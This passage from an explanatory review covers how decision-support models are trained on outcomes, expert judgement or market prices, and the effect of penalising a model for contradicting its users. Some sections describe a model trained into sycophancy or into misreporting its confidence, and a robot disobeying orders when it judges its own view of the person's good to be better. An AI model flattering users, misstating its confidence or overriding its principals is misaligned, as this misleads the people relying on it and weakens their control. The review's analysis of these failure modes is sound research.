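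*Future-as-Label* (2026) describes a way of training a model on outcomes. The system makes four forecasts of each event, waits for the result and reinforces the forecasts that gave it a higher probability. It subtracts the average reward from each forecast's reward, which preserves the size of the differences between rewards.

Other researchers have successfully trained models to forecast using outcomes. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with the Brier score as its reward. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's Brier score improved from 0.214 to 0.197, about the same as that of OpenAI's much larger o1. However, no single model that Turtel and colleagues tested beat Polymarket's prices. Training on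 outcomes can therefore teach a model to forecast, but these experiments don't show that it works better than training on prices for the same questions.

### How many similar events are there?

Lee and colleagues argue that the better signal depends on how many similar events the training data contain. When there are only a few, a market price is usually closer to the true probability than a result is, but the randomness in the results averages out over many events.

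Suppose each of a group of similar events has a 60% chance of happening. Market prices for them are 5 points too high on average, and each price also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The table shows how far off a model would typically be if it learned the average result or the average price.

| Similar events | Error from results (points) | Error from prices (points) |
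|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 11 |
| 10 | 15 | 6 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 5.0 |

Outcomes become a better training signal than prices after about 92 events. If the prices had no shared error, they would remain the better signal for any number of events. The case for outcomes therefore depends on the judges sharing a bias, not merely on their being unreliable.

Lee and colleagues worry that long training on outcomes will push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, which they see as a likely sign that the model isn't searching and reasoning properly. Reading the model's explanation may not reveal the problem. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that a model can reach conclusions that its stated reasoning doesn't support. This is especially hard to detect in forecasting, because nobody knows the outcome when the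 model makes its forecast. But Lee and colleagues also point out that a model trained only on market prices will struggle to beat the market.

One answer is to use both outcomes and expert judgement. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work that accepted any forecast between the market price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the result. If the market gave an event 60% and it happened, anything from 60% to 75% counted as correct. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) describes training a model to predict whether company takeovers will go through, using a mixture that changes over time. When a company announces a deal, the market's probability gets 30% of the weight in the training label and the eventual result gets 70%. If the market price implied a 10% chance of a bad outcome and the outcome was bad, the label would be 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 100% = 73%. The market's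 weight falls to zero as the deal approaches its conclusion and less remains uncertain.

### When the recorded outcome isn't the goal

The result of a Go game is exactly what the players care about, but most organisations record outcomes that are narrower than their goals. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem at a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect a social worker should investigate. They want to find children at risk, but the county's model predicts whether a child will be removed from home. A family that needs help but can safely stay together therefore counts as a negative example.

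If call workers followed such a model closely, the agency might investigate mainly the families it was going to separate. Families who could have benefited from earlier help would get less attention, even if the model were very accurate at its assigned task.

De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a healthcare example in which using the wrong outcome caused discrimination. A model that chose patients for extra care used their medical costs to measure how much care they needed. Black patients in the United States often had lower costs than white patients with similar needs, so the model could put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black ones. More data of the same kind would have reproduced this error.

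The outcome may also be missing, because the hotline learns what an investigation would find only if it investigates. Statisticians can sometimes correct for this by giving more weight to the few investigated cases that resemble the uninvestigated ones. But if call workers always reject a certain kind of report, there are no investigated cases of that kind to reweight.

Even when the outcome eventually becomes known, it can take a long time. For each call, the data recorded whether the child had left home within 730 days. A model that learned only from completed cases would always be about two years behind changes in the county's families and services.

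### Why overridden patients can do worse

Doctors' reasons for overriding a model can affect the outcome on their own. Suppose a model recommends drug A for 1,000 patients, and doctors sometimes prescribe drug B instead. The drugs work equally well. Of the 600 milder patients, 5% will go into hospital on either drug, and of the 400 sicker patients, 20% will. Doctors are more cautious with sicker patients, so they override the model for 280 of them but for only 60 of the milder ones.

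| | Doctor accepts drug A | Doctor overrides with drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Milder patients | 540, of whom 27 are admitted (5%) | 60, of whom 3 are admitted (5%) |
| Sicker patients | 120, of whom 24 are admitted (20%) | 280, of whom 56 are admitted (20%) |
| All patients | 660, of whom 51 are admitted (7.7%) | 340, of whom 59 are admitted (17.4%) |

The overridden patients were more than twice as likely to be hospitalised, although the overrides did not change any patient's outcome. A developer who compared only the totals would conclude that the doctors were harming patients, and might train the model to insist on drug A.

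A good override can look bad for the same reason. If drug B cut admissions among sicker patients from 20% to 15%, then 45 of the 340 overridden patients (13.2%) would go into hospital, still well above 7.7%. The doctors would get the blame even though they had prevented 14 admissions.

The developer can fix this by comparing patients who were equally sick, but only if the records show how sick each patient was. A doctor may have judged that partly from how breathless the patient looked on walking in, and may not have written it down. Singh and colleagues' plan to check their reward model against outcomes faces this problem, and so would any plan to train on those outcomes directly. Adding more patients would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

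### Using experts where they agree

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using experts' decisions as labels in cases where the experts would agree with one another, and outcomes everywhere else. Since each case usually has only one assessor, nobody can measure agreement directly. They estimate it as follows:

1. **Predict the experts.** The developer trains a model to predict what an expert will decide from the case record. If the model gives one decision a probability of at least 95%, and its probabilities are well calibrated, then experts really did make that decision in about 95% or more of such cases.
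2. **Check that the pattern isn't one person's habit.** If one call worker handles every night shift, the model may be predicting her decisions and not the profession's. The developer estimates how the prediction would change if each expert's cases counted slightly more in training.
3. **Keep the cases with broad support.** A case stays in the consistent group if many experts influence the prediction and mostly push it in the same direction, or if no expert influences it noticeably.
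4. **Mix the labels.** The developer trains the final model on the expert's decision for cases in the consistent group and on the recorded outcome for the rest.

De-Arteaga and colleagues measure how widely the influence is spread by ranking the experts from most to least influential and taking the average rank, weighted by influence. A low average means one or two experts are responsible for the prediction. With four experts whose influences are 5, 1, 1 and 1, the average is (1 × 5 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 1)/8 = 1.75. Four equal influences give 2.5.

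The first step also filters out most decisions based on private information. If call workers' decisions depended on something the caller said that isn't in the record, the model couldn't predict them with 95% confidence, so those cases keep their outcome labels. This prevents the method from treating unexplained decisions as general rules, but the model also learns nothing from information that only the experts have.

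When experts always reject a certain kind of report, no outcomes are recorded for it, but the experts' consistent decisions can serve as labels. Combining these labels with recorded outcomes improves on using outcomes alone if, in the cases where experts decide consistently, their decisions match the real goal more often than the recorded outcomes do. Nobody can confirm this from the data, because the data doesn't include the real goal.

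### What happened in the tests

De-Arteaga and colleagues first used simulations based on vital signs from real emergency patients. The recorded outcome was hospital admission, but the simulated goal was to prioritise patients who would be admitted, were over 65 or were in severe pain. Twenty simulated experts knew these criteria but were worst at recognising younger patients without severe pain who would be admitted. The table gives each model's AUC for finding patients who needed priority, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

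| Simulated experts | Trained on outcomes | Trained on experts | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide at random in their weak spot | 0.796 | 0.544 | 0.858 |
| Wrong 72% of the time in their weak spot | 0.796 | 0.432 | 0.860 |
| Half of them reject every woman | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.816 |
| All reject 80% of the women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.807 |
| All reject every woman | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.602 |

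The combined method beat both alternatives even when training on experts alone gave results worse than chance. However, the first two simulations suit the method very well, because the simulated experts were accurate where the outcome missed a patient's need and made their mistakes where the outcome recorded it. In practice, experts and records may be wrong about the same patients.

When every expert makes the same mistake every time (last row), the method treats their agreement as knowledge, copies the mistake, and does much worse than a model trained on outcomes alone. If all the experts reject 80% of the women who need priority, their decisions aren't predictable enough to pass the 95% test, so the method mostly ignores them. The method is therefore least reliable when a mistake is universal. If 85% of doctors refused SGLT2 inhibitors to patients with a potassium of 5.6, it would probably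 rely on outcomes for those patients, but if 97% refused, it could adopt the refusal as the correct answer.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking for signs of expert bias by comparing how often the model selects people from different groups with and without the experts' labels. When all the simulated experts rejected every woman, the gap between women's and men's selection rates shifted by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the other three simulations of bias. A large shift doesn't prove that the experts are biased, because the outcome labels may be biased instead, as with medical costs. Comparing groups can also show that doctors treat patients with high potassium differently, but not whether the different treatment is justified.

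The researchers then used 46,544 calls to the Allegheny County hotline from 2010 to 2014, before the county had a risk model. They tested the models on two further outcomes that they had kept out of training: whether the social worker found the report substantiated, and whether the agency offered the family services. They counted how many of the highest-scoring calls led to each outcome.

A model trained on removals was good at finding children who would be removed, but it gave too little priority to substantiated reports and families who were offered services. A model trained on call workers' decisions was better at prioritizing those cases but worse at finding removals. The combined model did considerably better than the removal model on the two held-out outcomes and about as well on removals. It didn't noticeably change the racial balance, since 50.0% of its top quarter of calls involved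 a Black child, compared with 48.8% for the removal model and 51.9% for the model trained on call workers' decisions.

This is good evidence that call workers notice kinds of risk that removals don't measure, but weaker evidence that they are right about those risks. Social workers decide whether a report is substantiated, and the agency decides whom to offer services, so the held-out outcomes are partly professional opinions too. If call workers and social workers shared a prejudice about some families, the combined model would score well by learning it. The test also covered only calls that the county had investigated. De-Arteaga and colleagues don't recommend deploying the model based on these results.

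### Which signal suits which task

Outcomes work best when they arrive quickly, measure the real goal and are available for every option. Few tasks meet all these conditions as well as Go does.

| Task | Suitable signal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Board games and formal proofs | Outcomes | A computer can check every result and try any option cheaply |
| Sales forecasts | Outcomes | Results arrive within days and there are many similar cases |
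| Elections and other rare events | Experts' or markets' probabilities, mixed with results | There are too few similar events to average out chance |
| Screening calls about children | Experts' decisions where they agree, outcomes elsewhere | The recorded outcome covers only part of the goal |
| Choosing a treatment | Outcomes from randomised trials | In ordinary records, sicker patients get different treatment |
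| Deciding what a patient values | The patient's and doctor's judgement | No later event can show which preference was correct |

Some tasks move between rows. A shop's sales are a good label for a demand forecast until the shelves are empty, when sales reflect how much stock there was rather than how much customers wanted. If a robot's task is to ring a bell, success is a good label unless someone also cares whether the robot might knock the bell over.

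For heart failure, the best data on outcomes come from clinical trials rather than the clinic's own log. The trials of SGLT2 inhibitors assigned the drug at random, so the patients who got it were no sicker on average than those who didn't. A developer could use the trials to decide what the model recommends by default, and use doctors' overrides only for matters the trials didn't measure, such as whether a patient is willing to take another tablet every day.

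## How can a model be penalised for disagreeing with its users?

A hospital could build its model on the SGLT2 trials and still find that most doctors reject the advice. One possible response is to add a disagreement penalty, so that the model contradicts its users less often. In the simplest version, a wrong answer costs 1 and a contradiction costs λ:

$$\text{loss} = \mathbb{1}[\text{model is wrong}] + \lambda \times \mathbb{1}[\text{model contradicts the user}]$$

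The symbol 𝟙 stands for 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false.

Suppose a doctor answers "no" to a yes-or-no question, and the model puts the chance that the right answer is "yes" at *q*. If the model answers "yes", its expected loss is 1 − *q* for the risk of error, plus λ for the contradiction. If it answers "no", its expected loss is *q*. It should therefore contradict her only if

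$$1 - q + \lambda < q \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{1+\lambda}{2}$$

Without a penalty, the model contradicts the user whenever it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of λ = 0.4, it has to be more than 70% sure, and with λ = 0.8, more than 90%. When λ reaches 1, the model always repeats the user's answer, so the penalty trains it to be sycophantic.

The penalty can also distort the model's stated confidence. A developer who trains a model to give probabilities would normally add the cross-entropy for the true outcome to λ times the cross-entropy for the user's answer. If the doctor answers "no", the loss is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of *q*/(1 + λ). This is above 50% exactly when *q* is above (1 + λ)/2, so the model contradicts the doctor in the same cases as before. But if the true chance is 80% and λ is 0.4, the model will report 57%. A developer can avoid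 this by training the prediction on outcomes alone and applying the penalty only to the decision to show it.

### Charging for the user's effort

The simple objective treats the model's answer as the final decision, although a doctor can ignore it. It also leaves undefined what the penalty λ represents. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022) proposed a more careful version in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, which they refined in *The Value of AI Advice* (2024). In their version, the expert decides first, the system either stays silent or advises the opposite, and the expert then makes the final decision. The penalty for a contradiction, α, represents the time and effort she spends resolving it. The system also estimates *p*, the chance that she will accept the advice.

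If a wrong decision costs 1 and the system stays silent, the expected loss is *q*, the chance that she is wrong. If it speaks, there are two ways to end up with a wrong decision: she accepts bad advice, or she rejects good advice. The expected loss is then

$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q + \alpha$$

Subtracting this from *q* gives *p*(2*q* − 1) − α, so the advice is worth giving only if

$$p(2q-1) > \alpha$$

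Suppose the system is 80% sure and the expert accepts such advice half the time. The left side is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The system should speak if α is 0.1 but stay silent if α is 0.35, even though its advice would be right four times in five. If she always accepted advice, *p* would be 1 and the rule would reduce to the simple one, with α in place of λ. The table shows how sure the system must be for other values.

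| Chance that the user accepts | Confidence needed at α = 0.1 | Confidence needed at α = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55% | 67.5% |
| 50% | 60% | 85% |
| 20% | 75% | Never worth advising |
| 10% | Never worth advising | Never worth advising |

The system therefore shows the least advice to the users who reject it most often. In Singh and colleagues' example, early-career nurse practitioners overrode the SGLT2 recommendation 80% of the time, so *p* would be 0.2. At α = 0.35 the system would never show them the recommendation, even if it were certain. This is suppression bias again, but here the system is following its objective correctly. A clinic that wanted the nurses' patients to get the drug would have to raise *p*, for example by helping the nurses start it safely.

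Much also depends on α, which an organisation has to choose. If α is 0.1, resolving ten contradictions counts as much as one wrong decision. That may be reasonable for a loan officer. But if each contradiction takes a doctor five minutes to resolve, a wrong decision counts only as much as 50 minutes of her time, which is far too little when the mistake could put a patient in hospital.

### Tests on simulated users

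Wolczynski and colleagues built TeamRules, a system that gives advice as if-then rules. In the 2022 version, training gives more weight to errors in cases where the user is likely to accept advice. The system can therefore be inaccurate where the user is likely to reject its advice, if this improves its advice elsewhere.

The researchers tested it on two artificial datasets and three others, about loans, income and employees leaving their jobs. All the users were programs. Each was perfect or nearly perfect on some cases and much weaker on others, and they differed in when they accepted advice. The table gives the percentage of wrong final decisions on the loan data when contradicting the user carried no penalty. The last column is for a system trained only to be accurate, which advised on every case.

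| When the simulated user accepts advice | User alone | TeamRules | Advice on every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only where the user is weak | 22.9 | 11.1 | 10.0 |
| Mostly where the user is weak | 22.9 | 21.1 | 24.1 |
| Only where the user is already right | 22.0 | 22.0 | 41.2 |

The last user rejected advice when it was needed and accepted it when it could only do harm. Constant advice nearly doubled this user's errors, while TeamRules learned to give no advice. But with the first user, who judged advice perfectly, constant advice led to the fewest errors on three of the five datasets. Selective advice helps most when people are poor at telling good advice from bad, or when contradictions are heavily penalised.

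In these tests, TeamRules had exact information about when each user would accept advice. In others, it had to estimate this from limited data. With α at 0.3, it generally beat a method that ignored acceptance, even when its estimates were only 60% to 85% accurate, depending on the setting.

The 2022 version used a cruder test, which blocked any advice with less than a 50% chance of acceptance. Suppose the system's confidence is 99%, the chance of acceptance is 40% and the penalty α is 0.1. The expected benefit is 0.4 × 0.98 ≈ 0.39, almost four times the penalty, but the 2022 version would have withheld the advice. The 2024 version would give it, because it compares the benefit with the penalty.

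For that version, the researchers used data on heart disease, loans and employees. They again simulated the experts, but based how the experts responded to advice on earlier research with real people, who were more likely to accept advice when the AI was more confident than they were. In one heart-disease setting, the expert was right 83% of the time and the ordinary model 78%. When the ordinary model gave advice on every case, it made the final decisions worse, even when contradictions carried no penalty. TeamRules either improved the expert's decisions or made them no worse.

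One case study simulated an overconfident heart specialist who was right for 90% of men and 60% of women but 97.5% confident about every patient. The specialist's overall accuracy of 87.5% implies that only about one patient in twelve was a woman, yet 65% of TeamRules' advice was about women. The specialist was almost twice as likely to accept this advice as the ordinary model's advice about women, because TeamRules had specialised in rules that were highly accurate for women, which let it show high confidence. A version that ignored whether the specialist would accept its advice was also accurate about women, but the specialist rejected more of its advice about them.

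In a second case study, missing heart disease counted three times as much as a false alarm, and contradictions carried no penalty. If the expert thinks a patient is healthy and the system puts the chance of disease at *q*, the expected benefit of contradicting the expert is now *p*(3*q* − (1 − *q*)), or *p*(4*q* − 1). This is positive whenever *q* is above 25%, so the system should give many warnings that turn out to be wrong. Only 35% of TeamRules' contradictions were right. The expert's total errors rose by 17.6%, but the weighted total fell because the expert missed far fewer sick patients. With the ordinary model, errors rose by 41.4% and the weighted total hardly changed.

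The simulation didn't lower the expert's trust after so many false warnings. A real doctor who found that two warnings in three were wrong would probably start to ignore them, which would lower *p* and could eliminate the gain. Wolczynski and colleagues leave tests with real experts to future work.

### Training for the value of the joint decision

A developer can take account of users without penalising the model for disagreeing with them. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, trained models to maximise the expected value of the final decision minus the user's effort. The user sees the model's advice first, and can either accept it without effort or spend effort doing the task herself.

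In the main experiments, the simulated user earned 1 point for a correct decision, lost 1 for a wrong one, and lost half a point if she did the task herself. She was always right when she did it herself, so she earned 0.5. Accepting advice that is right with probability *r* earns 2*r* − 1 on average, so a rational user accepts it when the model is at least 75% confident. Below 75% she ignores the model, and its accuracy makes no difference. Training can therefore give up accuracy on uncertain cases to gain accuracy on cases where she will rely on the model.

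The threshold falls if the user is less accurate. If she would be right 90% of the time, she earns 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.3 points by doing the task herself, the same as she would earn by accepting advice that is right only 65% of the time. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) uses a similar model to show that effort can make it rational to defer to an AI that is less accurate than oneself. Users may therefore accept advice often only because checking it is tiring. Wolczynski and colleagues' set-up partly avoids this problem, because the expert does the work before seeing the advice.

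Training for joint value usually raised the expected value that Bansal and colleagues calculated from the model's probabilities, but the points users would have earned fell on all four real datasets. For a linear model predicting deaths in hospital, the expected value rose from 0.694 to 0.760, while the points earned fell from 0.800 to 0.765. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to a known problem in machine learning, a mismatch between what training optimises and what the evaluation measures.

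The formula they used suggests a more specific cause. It scores accepted advice by the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Take a model that is right 80% of the time on some group of cases:

| What the model reports | Average training score | Average points earned |
|---|---|---|
| 80% confidence | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 100% confidence | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Less than 75%, so the user does the task | 0.50 | 0.50 |

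The honest report gets the lowest training score, although it earns as many points as the exaggerated one. Training can therefore make the model either overconfident or uncertain about everything. The second happened on the loan data, so the user had to do every task herself and earned 0.5 points. With the ordinary model, she would have earned 0.575.

Overconfidence is the more dangerous of the two because the simulated user completely trusts the model's stated confidence. Bansal and colleagues warn that this policy could be dangerous in real settings, where a model can be confidently wrong after conditions change.

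### Protecting habits instead of opinions

Users also learn from experience when to trust a model, and an update can make that knowledge out of date. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor whose model predicts which patients will return to hospital. It is right 95% of the time, and she has learned to trust it for elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a model that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. She doesn't know this, so she keeps trusting its predictions for them.

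Their remedy penalises the new model for errors that the old one didn't make:

$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda_c \times \mathbb{1}[\text{old model was right}] \times L_{\text{new}}$$

$L_{\text{new}}$ is the new model's ordinary loss, measured against the true answer. When λ_c is 1, a case that the old model got right counts twice in training. The formula does not include the user's opinion.

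Bansal and colleagues also tried penalising the new model for giving different probabilities from the old one, which teaches it to copy the old model's mistakes as well as its successes. The table compares both penalties with one for contradicting the user.

| What the new model does | Penalty for contradicting the user | Penalty for differing from the old model | Penalty for new errors |
|---|---|---|---|
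| Corrects an old error that the user also makes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Makes a new error that the user also makes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rightly contradicts the user, as the old model did | Yes | No | No |

If an old model did not recommend SGLT2 inhibitors for patients with high potassium and a new one correctly did, every penalty except the new-error penalty would count this improvement against the new model.

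An update can make a model wrong in many cases where users have learned to trust it. Bansal and colleagues trained one model on 200 examples and its replacement on 5,000. When they used logistic regression to predict deaths in hospital, the AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the replacement was right on only 40% of the cases that the first model had got right. Adding the new-error penalty preserved more of these correct answers. A moderate penalty reduced predictive performance only slightly, while a heavy one could reduce it considerably. The new-error penalty gave a better trade-off than the copying penalties on all three datasets, which covered reoffending, credit and hospital deaths. Bansal and colleagues also studied updates with crowdworkers, but the experiments described here used only existing data.

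A developer can give more weight to the cases a particular user sees. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, describe a doctor who specialises in moles on the face. An update raises a model's overall accuracy from 70% to 90% but lowers it to 60% for facial moles. On existing datasets, personalised training improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by around 20% on average. In a test on students' answers, the gain was over 300% for one of the ten users, but three did slightly worse than with the ordinary penalty.

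### When silence hides good advice

The main objection to a disagreement penalty is that it suppresses advice that would have helped. Suppose that in 100 cases the system is 80% confident that the expert is wrong, and she accepts half of its advice. If it advised her every time, she would correct 40 mistakes and spoil 10 good decisions, a net gain of 30. At α = 0.35 the system withholds its advice, because the penalty treats 100 contradictions as being as bad as 35 wrong decisions, which outweighs the gain. If the time she would lose is really only as bad as five wrong decisions, withholding the advice leaves her patients much worse off. A manager who raises α to stop complaints about interruptions may never see this loss, because she can't override advice she never receives, so there are no overrides to count.

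Withholding advice can also mislead the expert. In Wolczynski and colleagues' system, it has the same effect on the decision as recommending the expert's own answer. A doctor who knows that the system warns her about mistakes may take its silence as agreement, even if it had estimated an 80% chance that she was wrong.

Defenders of a penalty can reply that the 80% may itself be wrong. A model's confidence usually comes from the facts in its inputs, but the user's disagreement is evidence too. Suppose a model is 85% sure, and a doctor who is right 90% of the time disagrees. If their errors are independent, the chance that the model is right is

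$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.1}{0.85 \times 0.1 + 0.15 \times 0.9} \approx 39\%$$

A model that ignored the expert's answer would contradict her and usually be wrong. The 2024 version of TeamRules has this weakness when it decides whether to offer its answer, because it estimates the chance of each answer from the case's features without considering the expert's answer.

A simple penalty can correct for this. Under the same assumption, the model should contradict a user only when its confidence is higher than her accuracy. For a user with accuracy *a*, the right penalty is λ = 2*a* − 1. If a doctor is 90% accurate, for example, the threshold is 90% and the right penalty is 0.8.

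But a single penalty assumes that doctors are equally reliable in every case. If doctors are right 90% of the time overall but only 40% of the time when they refuse SGLT2 inhibitors because of potassium, λ = 0.8 discourages the model from correcting them when they are wrong about potassium. A developer would do better to measure how often the model is right when it contradicts doctors about a given kind of decision, and use that as *q*. That measurement requires outcome labels or trial results. The developer can then add a separate penalty for taking up the doctor's time.

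### When obeying beats second-guessing

Another reason for a model to defer is that it may lack information about some of what the user cares about. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses a person who gives orders to a robot that can disobey. They share the goal of doing what is best for the person, but only she knows what that is. The robot infers her preferences from her orders, then takes the action that seems best for her.

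In their model she doesn't always give the best order. The more she would benefit from an option, the more likely she is to choose it, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. With the amount of noise they used in most of their simulations, she would choose the better of two options 62% of the time if it were worth one point more. A robot that had learned her preferences perfectly would choose the better option every time, so in such cases it would disobey 38% of her orders and leave her better off.

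Milli and colleagues prove that a robot acting on its best estimate of a person's preferences does at least as well for her, on average, as one that obeys her every order, provided its model of her is correct. The two do equally well only if she never makes a mistake. The more mistakes she makes, the more she eventually gains from a robot that can disobey, but the longer the robot takes to learn what she wants.

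If the robot's model leaves out something she cares about, however, the robot disobeys more often than it should, and she may be better off with one that simply follows orders. Adding irrelevant features to its model is safer. The robot becomes more obedient than necessary, but in the simulations it still did better than one that always obeyed. The researchers conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that developers should err on the side of obedience until then.

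One of their examples has three options along a line. Suppose a medical model can score a drug only by multiplying its dose by a fixed number. If the number is positive, 10 mg scores highest, and if it is negative, no drug at all scores highest. Because 5 mg can never score highest, a doctor who orders it to balance the benefit against the side effects will look mistaken every time.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect when a robot's model of its user lacks a feature. A robot that assumes the user has whichever preferences make her orders most probable should nearly always follow her first order, since some set of preferences will usually explain it. If the robot would refuse even that order, its model probably lacks a feature, and it should go back to obeying her. Similarly, if no setting of the medical model could explain an order for 5 mg, that would be a reason to add side effects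 to the model's inputs. A fixed penalty for disagreement would never prompt anyone to add them.

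## Does reducing disagreement improve the decisions people and models make together?

The TeamRules experiments tested its disagreement penalty only on simulated users. The evidence from real people is less direct. It comes from experiments that varied when or how a system disagreed with its users and measured what the users did.

### Warehouse workers who took bigger boxes

The most favourable result comes from the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Packers there get instructions from an algorithm on which items to put in which box and in what order. The algorithm is designed to fill each box as fully as possible. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically by switching to a larger box, and that these departures slowed them down.

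Sun and colleagues give two reasons why packers depart from the algorithm's instructions. Sometimes the packer knows something the algorithm doesn't, such as that a coat will squash down, and finds a better solution. At other times she can't or doesn't want to follow a complicated instruction exactly, as when six items fit only if she turns each one a particular way.

The researchers trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They then randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. According to Northwestern University's page on the paper, the experiment covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages over two weeks in 2018. Workers moved 23.8% of the targeted packages to a larger box under the new algorithm, compared with 29.5% under the old one, and average packing time for targeted packages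 fell by 4.5%. (These shares are from the published version. The Northwestern page gives 24.5% and 30.1%.) Washington University's Olin Blog reported that the algorithm could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

The new algorithm eliminated only about a fifth of the switches it targeted, and anticipating them probably wastes some cardboard. Under the old algorithm, workers packed about 705 of every 1,000 targeted packages without switching to a larger box. If the new algorithm prescribed a larger box for all 1,000, it would waste cardboard on most of them.

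Still, the gain in speed is real, because packing time depends on what the worker is willing to do, which the old algorithm did not account for. An instruction she is going to ignore is a bad one, no matter how neatly the items would have fitted.

Suppose a model predicts that a doctor will refuse an SGLT2 inhibitor because she thinks its effect on potassium is dangerous, so it recommends a referral instead. She will override the model less often, but the drug's effect on her patient doesn't depend on what she believes about it. If she refuses because the follow-up blood tests take too much of her time, her reason is more like the packer's, and a simpler test schedule might help. A developer who wants to copy Alibaba's method therefore needs to know why people override the model. It also helped that Alibaba could measure packing time, which doesn't depend on whether anyone agreed with the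 algorithm.

### A more accurate model with unfamiliar mistakes

Bansal and colleagues, who proposed penalising an updated model for new errors, also tested updates on people. They hired crowdworkers to play a game with an AI called Marvin. In each round the player saw an object, such as a blue square, and Marvin labelled it defective or not. Accepting the label earned the player 4 cents if it was right and lost her 16 cents if it was wrong. She could instead pay for a perfect answer, which meant she earned nothing that round.

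Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted its labels would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, she had to learn when it was wrong. For instance, Marvin might be wrong only about blue squares.

After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. For some players, the new version made no new errors. It might now fail only on small blue squares, for example. These players earned more than they would have with the old version. For others, it failed on objects that the old version had labelled correctly, and they earned less than they would have without the update, even though Marvin had become more accurate.

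This can happen because a player loses 16 cents for accepting a wrong label and earns only 4 for accepting a right one. A player who accepts every label except those for blue squares earns an average of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents a round from the old Marvin. Suppose the new one is wrong about 15% of objects, all of kinds for which she has learned to trust its labels. Until she notices, she will earn an average of 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents a round. Players in the experiment gradually learned the new pattern, and their scores stabilized again.

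This is good evidence for keeping a model's mistakes predictable, but little evidence about the effects of disagreeing with users' opinions. The researchers assigned the correct labels at random to keep players from learning to judge the objects themselves, so the players had no opinions for Marvin to contradict. A doctor could use her own knowledge to catch some of an updated model's new errors. But Marvin's players found out after every round whether they had been right, and a doctor who has to wait months to find out might go on trusting the model when it is wrong for much longer.

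### When an AI sometimes withholds advice

A system can also reduce disagreement by staying silent. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, ran a preregistered experiment on how this affects people's willingness to take advice later. Participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants picked an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer. They never found out whether they had been right.

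In one group, the AI advised on every decision. In the other, it displayed "No advice available" for two of the eight. The researchers had told this group that the AI would give advice when its input was judged beneficial, but they chose the two decisions at random. On the last two decisions, the AI advised everyone to switch to a good option they hadn't picked. The table shows how often they took the advice.

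| | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The "experts" were the people who rated their own financial skills most highly, and they weren't necessarily professionals. The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant, but the fall among everyone else could have been due to chance. People's actual accuracy didn't predict how they responded to the silences, so their belief in their own competence was apparently what mattered.

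Withholding advice seems to have done more to keep experts' acceptance of the AI's advice from falling than to raise it. Among experts whose first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 56.7% to 41.4% during the experiment when the AI always gave advice, and rose from 60.6% to 67.2% when it sometimes withheld it. These figures come from only 182 answers.

Wolczynski and colleagues think that constant advice tires experts, because they have to weigh each recommendation against their own confident judgement. Experts did report about 20% less mental burden when the AI sometimes withheld advice, while everyone else reported no change. But the researchers estimate that this relief raised experts' acceptance by about 2.3 percentage points, out of a total difference of 15, which leaves most of the effect unexplained.

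They also considered whether contradictions caused the drop in acceptance, since the AI that always advised contradicted people more often. Among the experts who used that AI, the number of disagreements they had seen didn't predict whether they accepted advice at the end. If anything, acceptance fell more among those who had seen fewer. Only about half of the 115 experts were in this comparison, so it could have missed a moderate effect. If the finding holds up, though, a disagreement penalty addresses the wrong problem. Experts would be tiring of frequent advice, including messages that confirm their answers, and the penalty does nothing to reduce those.

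Withholding advice can also lead people to accept fewer good recommendations. Suppose the acceptance rates in the table held over 100 decisions, and the system withheld advice at random on a quarter of them, as in the experiment. Self-rated experts would accept 40 good recommendations (53.3% of 75) instead of 38, while everyone else would accept 51 instead of 73. Withholding advice at random therefore barely helps the experts and does considerable harm to the others. It would be worthwhile only if the system withheld mainly the least useful advice.

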